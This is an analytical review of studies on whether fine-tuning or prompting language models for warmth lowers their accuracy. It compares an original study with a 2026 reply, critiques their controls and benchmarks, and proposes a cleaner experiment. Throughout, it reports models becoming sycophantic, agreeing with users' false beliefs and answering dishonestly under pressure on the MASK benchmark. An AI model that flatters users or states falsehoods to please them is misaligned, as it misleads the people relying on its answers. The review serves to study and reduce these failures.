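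This goes a little too far, because a cold tone is not a neutral one. Let *T* be the change in accuracy from training on these conversations in their original tone, *W* the further change from making the answers warm, and *C* the further change from making them cold. The experiment measured

warm model − original model = *T* + *W* and cold model − original model = *T* + *C*.

On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy changed by −9.7 points with warm training and by −1.2 with cold training. Subtracting the second change from the first removes *T*, which is common to both, and gives *W* − *C* = −8.5. For Llama 3.1 70B, the changes were −4.8 and +7.1, so *W* − *C* = −11.9. The cold-training control shows convincingly that warm training is worse for accuracy than cold training, but it can't show how much of the difference is harm from warmth and how much is benefit from coldness.

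Llama's gain of 7 points suggests that training on cold answers had its own effect, perhaps because practice at giving the facts first made the model more accurate. If so, the cold tone could also have hidden some damage from the training itself. Still, for warmth to be entirely harmless to Qwen, training on the conversations would have to make it 9.7 points worse, and the cold tone would have to recover 8.5 of those points. Such a large effect from tone seems unlikely, but only a comparison with a model trained on the same conversations in a neutral tone could rule it out.

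### Asking for warmth in a prompt

A prompt avoids this problem because it involves no training, so *T* is zero. Ibrahim and colleagues gave three of the original models the warmth instructions as a prompt. The effect was weaker and less consistent than that of fine-tuning. On plain questions, Qwen's accuracy fell from 82.6% to 78.5%, while Llama 3.1 70B's rose from 78.1% to 82.5%. When the user stated a false belief, Qwen's accuracy fell more, from 78.8% to 69.5%, and Llama's stayed at about 72%.

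In the October reply, *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*, Shi, Mehreen and colleagues (2026) tried the same instructions on two other models. The table compares these instructions with a minimal prompt that asked for direct, accurate answers.

| Test | GPT-4o mini: minimal | GPT-4o mini: warm | Llama 3.1 8B: minimal | Llama 3.1 8B: warm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
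| TriviaQA | 73% | 62% | 66% | 69% |
| TruthfulQA | 82% | 81% | 74% | 58% |
| MedQA | 76% | 73% | 55% | 43% |
| GSM8K | 92% | 85% | 39% | 65% |

Llama's losses on TruthfulQA and MedQA are large, and training data can't explain them. They are among the best evidence that warmth lowers accuracy, even though they come from the group that disputes this. But the warm prompt was also much longer than the minimal one, and long prompts can lower accuracy regardless of their content. Llama also improved in maths, which shows that something besides warmth affected its results. Shi and colleagues suggest that the detailed instructions helped the model organise its reasoning.

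With shorter prompts, Llama apparently became less accurate only when warmth took priority over everything else. A prompt that simply asked it to be friendly did not lower its scores on TruthfulQA or MedQA. One that made emotional connection the highest priority lowered them to 68% and 52%. A prompt that asked for warmth on emotional topics and directness on factual ones raised them to 80% and 62%.

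Playing an agreeable character can also make a model more sycophantic. *Too Nice to Tell the Truth* (2026) reports that nine of thirteen models agreed with users more when playing more agreeable personas. The correlation was 0.87 in Llama 3.1 8B, but GPT-OSS 20B tended to agree with users less when its persona was more agreeable.

### The same conversations in their original tone

Shi and colleagues compared tones by training three copies of each model on 15,870 ShareGPT conversations. The first copy learned from the original answers, which they call "no-tone", and the second from warm rewrites. The third learned from rewrites in an *adaptive* tone: direct for facts, firm when the user was mistaken, professional for medical or legal questions, and warm for personal troubles.

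The researchers suspected that training on the conversations themselves lowered the test scores. ShareGPT is mostly long, varied chats, whereas the tests are single factual or reasoning questions. A model that learns to imitate the chats may get worse at the tests, an effect known as *distribution shift*.

To test this, they also built a smaller set of 4,803 examples that resembled the tests, including maths, logic and medical exam questions. GPT-4o wrote the answers in a warm or an adaptive tone. The table gives scores on the four tests that overlap with the original study and leaves out the adaptive version of the ShareGPT training.

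| Model and test | Before training | ShareGPT, no-tone | ShareGPT, warm | Matched data, warm | Matched data, adaptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B: TriviaQA | 66% | 64% | 60% | 66% | 67% |
| TruthfulQA | 74% | 65% | 65% | 74% | 71% |
| MedQA | 59% | 57% | 56% | 59% | 55% |
| MASK | 50% | 34% | 42% | 27% | 42% |
| Qwen3 8B: TriviaQA | 54% | 49% | 45% | 51% | 57% |
| TruthfulQA | 82% | 73% | 76% | 80% | 78% |
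| MedQA | 66% | 63% | 62% | 68% | 64% |
| MASK | 31% | 63% | 65% | 22% | 51% |
| DeepSeek-R1 8B: TriviaQA | 49% | 35% | 44% | 49% | 45% |
| TruthfulQA | 73% | 70% | 71% | 73% | 73% |
| MedQA | 68% | 58% | 59% | 66% | 64% |
| MASK | 68% | 42% | 57% | 55% | 62% |

On the three tests other than MASK, accuracy fell by an average of 6.3 points with no-tone training and 5.9 points with warm training, so *T* is about −6 and *W* is about zero. A researcher who had trained only the warm models would have attributed the whole loss to warmth.

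The models differed in ways the average doesn't show. DeepSeek-R1 lost much more from no-tone training (9.0 points) than from warm training (5.3 points). The other two models lost slightly more from warm training, mostly on TriviaQA. Those two differences are small enough to be chance, since each model had only one training run of each kind and TriviaQA had 500 questions.

Warm training on the matched data lowered scores on the three tests by an average of only 0.6 points. This supports the idea that the training material matters more than the tone, but two other differences could also have made the drop smaller. The matched set was less than a third the size of the ShareGPT set, so one pass through it changed the models less. GPT-4o also wrote the matched answers from scratch, whereas the ShareGPT answers came from an older ChatGPT. A fairer test would have used the same number of examples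 from each source, with answers from the same model.

### Evidence in the reply for a cost of warmth

The reply's clearest sign of harm from warm training came from the MASK benchmark. MASK pressures a model to say something false, for example by asking for an article that proves the moon landings were a hoax, and checks whether the model contradicts what it says when asked directly. A low score therefore indicates dishonesty under pressure rather than ignorance. After warm training on the matched data, Llama's score fell from 50% to 27%, DeepSeek-R1's from 68% to 55%, and Qwen3's from 31% to 22%. All three models did better after adaptive training on the same questions.

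The matched experiment did not include a version trained without a particular tone, so the training itself could have caused these falls. The comparison with adaptive training does show that the choice of tone mattered. However, some of the adaptive answers firmly corrected mistaken users, which may have taught the models honesty directly.

MASK scores were also unstable. Shi and colleagues later measured the same models on 100 of the 125 questions as a baseline for another experiment. The untrained Llama scored 36% and the warm one 29%, a gap of 7 points instead of 23. Leaving out 25 questions can't explain the untrained model's lower score, because a model that gets 63 of 125 right must get at least 38 of any 100 right. Either the scores vary from run to run or some setting had changed. The warm versions of Llama and DeepSeek-R1 scored lower both times, so the direction of the effect is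 more reliable than its size.

A small reinforcement learning experiment had similar results. When Shi and colleagues rewarded Qwen2.5 7B mainly for empathy, its scores fell by about 6 points on both TriviaQA and MASK, did not change on TruthfulQA, and rose by 2 points on MedQA. They trained only one model once and did not train a comparison model with a different reward.

### Why the two studies don't settle it

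The reply is not a repeat of the original study with one control added, because several other things changed too.

| | Original study | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Models | five, from Llama 3.1 8B to GPT-4o | three, all with about 8 billion parameters |
| ShareGPT training | 1,617 conversations, two passes | 15,870 conversations, one pass |
| Comparison tone | cold | no-tone |
| TruthfulQA and MedQA | written answers, marked by GPT-4o | multiple choice |
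| TriviaQA | written answers, marked by GPT-4o | exact match with the key |
| User's stated view | a wrong answer to the question | an opinion on politics, philosophy or language research |

The reply's models were trained on about five times as many conversations as the original study's, with twice the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Training this strong could easily damage a model's general abilities in a way the original training did not. In the original study, warm training lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score on GSM8K by only 2 points, from 77% to 75%. In the reply, no-tone training lowered it by 14, from 39% to 25%. The same model's starting scores differ so much that the two studies must also have tested it differently. The reply's prompt asked for a concise answer in a fixed format, which probably left Llama less room to reason.

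The change to multiple choice may matter even more. The original study found little or no harm for most of its models on MMLU, which is also a multiple-choice test. Its evidence against warmth came from answers in which the model could sympathise, hedge and agree. A model that has to pick A or B can't hedge by saying that opinions differ on the moon landings. The reply may therefore have found no extra harm from warmth partly because it used a format in which that harm was least likely to appear.

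The no-tone control is also flawed because GPT-4o rewrote the warm answers but not the no-tone ones, so the two differ in authorship as well as tone. If GPT-4o tidied up or corrected the old ChatGPT answers while rewriting them, this could have offset a real loss of accuracy from warmth. Reber and colleagues' remedy for this kind of side effect, passing every version through the rewriter, would also work here.

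The reply also doesn't test the finding about false beliefs. Its sycophancy test uses opinions, which have no correct answer, and the untrained models already sided with the user at least 93% of the time, so warm training had little room to increase sycophancy. Shi and colleagues did add sad, angry, happy and desperate remarks to factual questions from TriviaQA, TruthfulQA and MedQA. These remarks did not consistently lower the warm models' accuracy more than the untrained models'. But these warm models were trained on matched data, so the result doesn't show how the original study's models would have reacted.

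Each study therefore supports a narrower claim than its title, and the two narrower claims can both be true. The original study shows that warm training on ShareGPT leads to more errors than cold training on the same conversations. The reply shows that training small models heavily on ShareGPT can lower their scores without any change of tone, and that warm training need not lower scores much if the examples resemble the test.

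### An experiment that would decide

The simplest way to settle the dispute would be to repeat the original study with the same models, conversations and settings, and add a neutral version. GPT-4o would write warm, cold and neutral versions of each original answer. Three copies of each model would each train on one of these versions, and a fourth would train on the original answers to show the effect of the rewriting itself.

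If Ibrahim and colleagues are right that warmth reduces accuracy, the neutral models should be about as accurate as the untrained ones, and the warm models clearly less accurate. If training on the conversations is the cause instead, the neutral and warm models should lose about the same amount of accuracy. A result in between would show how much each contributes.

The models should answer in their own words, both when the user states a false belief and when the user doesn't. A separate model could reduce each reply to a bare answer to hide the tone from the grader, and people could check a sample of these answers in each style. Each version would also need several training runs. If exactly one of the two models is right on a fifth of about 1,600 questions, the standard error of their difference in accuracy is about 1 percentage point. That is small enough to detect an effect of 3 or 4 points,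 unless repeated runs of the same training differ by that much.

### Warm answers that still disagree

Developers may be able to avoid the trade-off between warmth and accuracy even if it is real. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest rewarding both together, or training on examples of someone disagreeing warmly but honestly, as a skilled therapist might.

Ogasawara, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Orthogonal and Parametrized Multi-Attribute Steering of LLMs*, tried to separate warmth from sycophancy inside a model by adding directions to its hidden states. In Llama 2 7B, pushing towards warmth raised the warmth score from 61.5 to 66.0 and barely changed sycophancy, which went from 85.0 to 84.5. This is weak evidence that warmth is harmless, because sycophancy was already so high. Pushing against sycophancy lowered it to 46.0 but also cut warmth to 26.5. When the researchers pushed towards warmth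 and against sycophancy at once, and corrected for the overlap between the two directions, sycophancy was 51.5 and warmth 43.0. Without the correction, warmth was 30.0. The two traits are partly separable in this model, though reducing sycophancy still made it much less warm. The experiment didn't measure factual errors.

Cheung and Yang changed the training data instead. They also used ShareGPT, but had GPT-4o rewrite the users' messages to be blunt and sceptical, and the answers to be warm and calming. They wanted to keep the model from learning that being warm means going along with the user. All four models they tested gave harmful answers less often than before this training, and sounded warmer. Ordinary warmth training had made two of the four easier to talk into harmful answers.

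They measured safety, and scores on MMLU fell modestly, so the method may not protect accuracy. It could be adapted to do so by having users in the training conversations state false beliefs and having the warm answers correct them. The original study's questions with false beliefs could be used to test whether that works.
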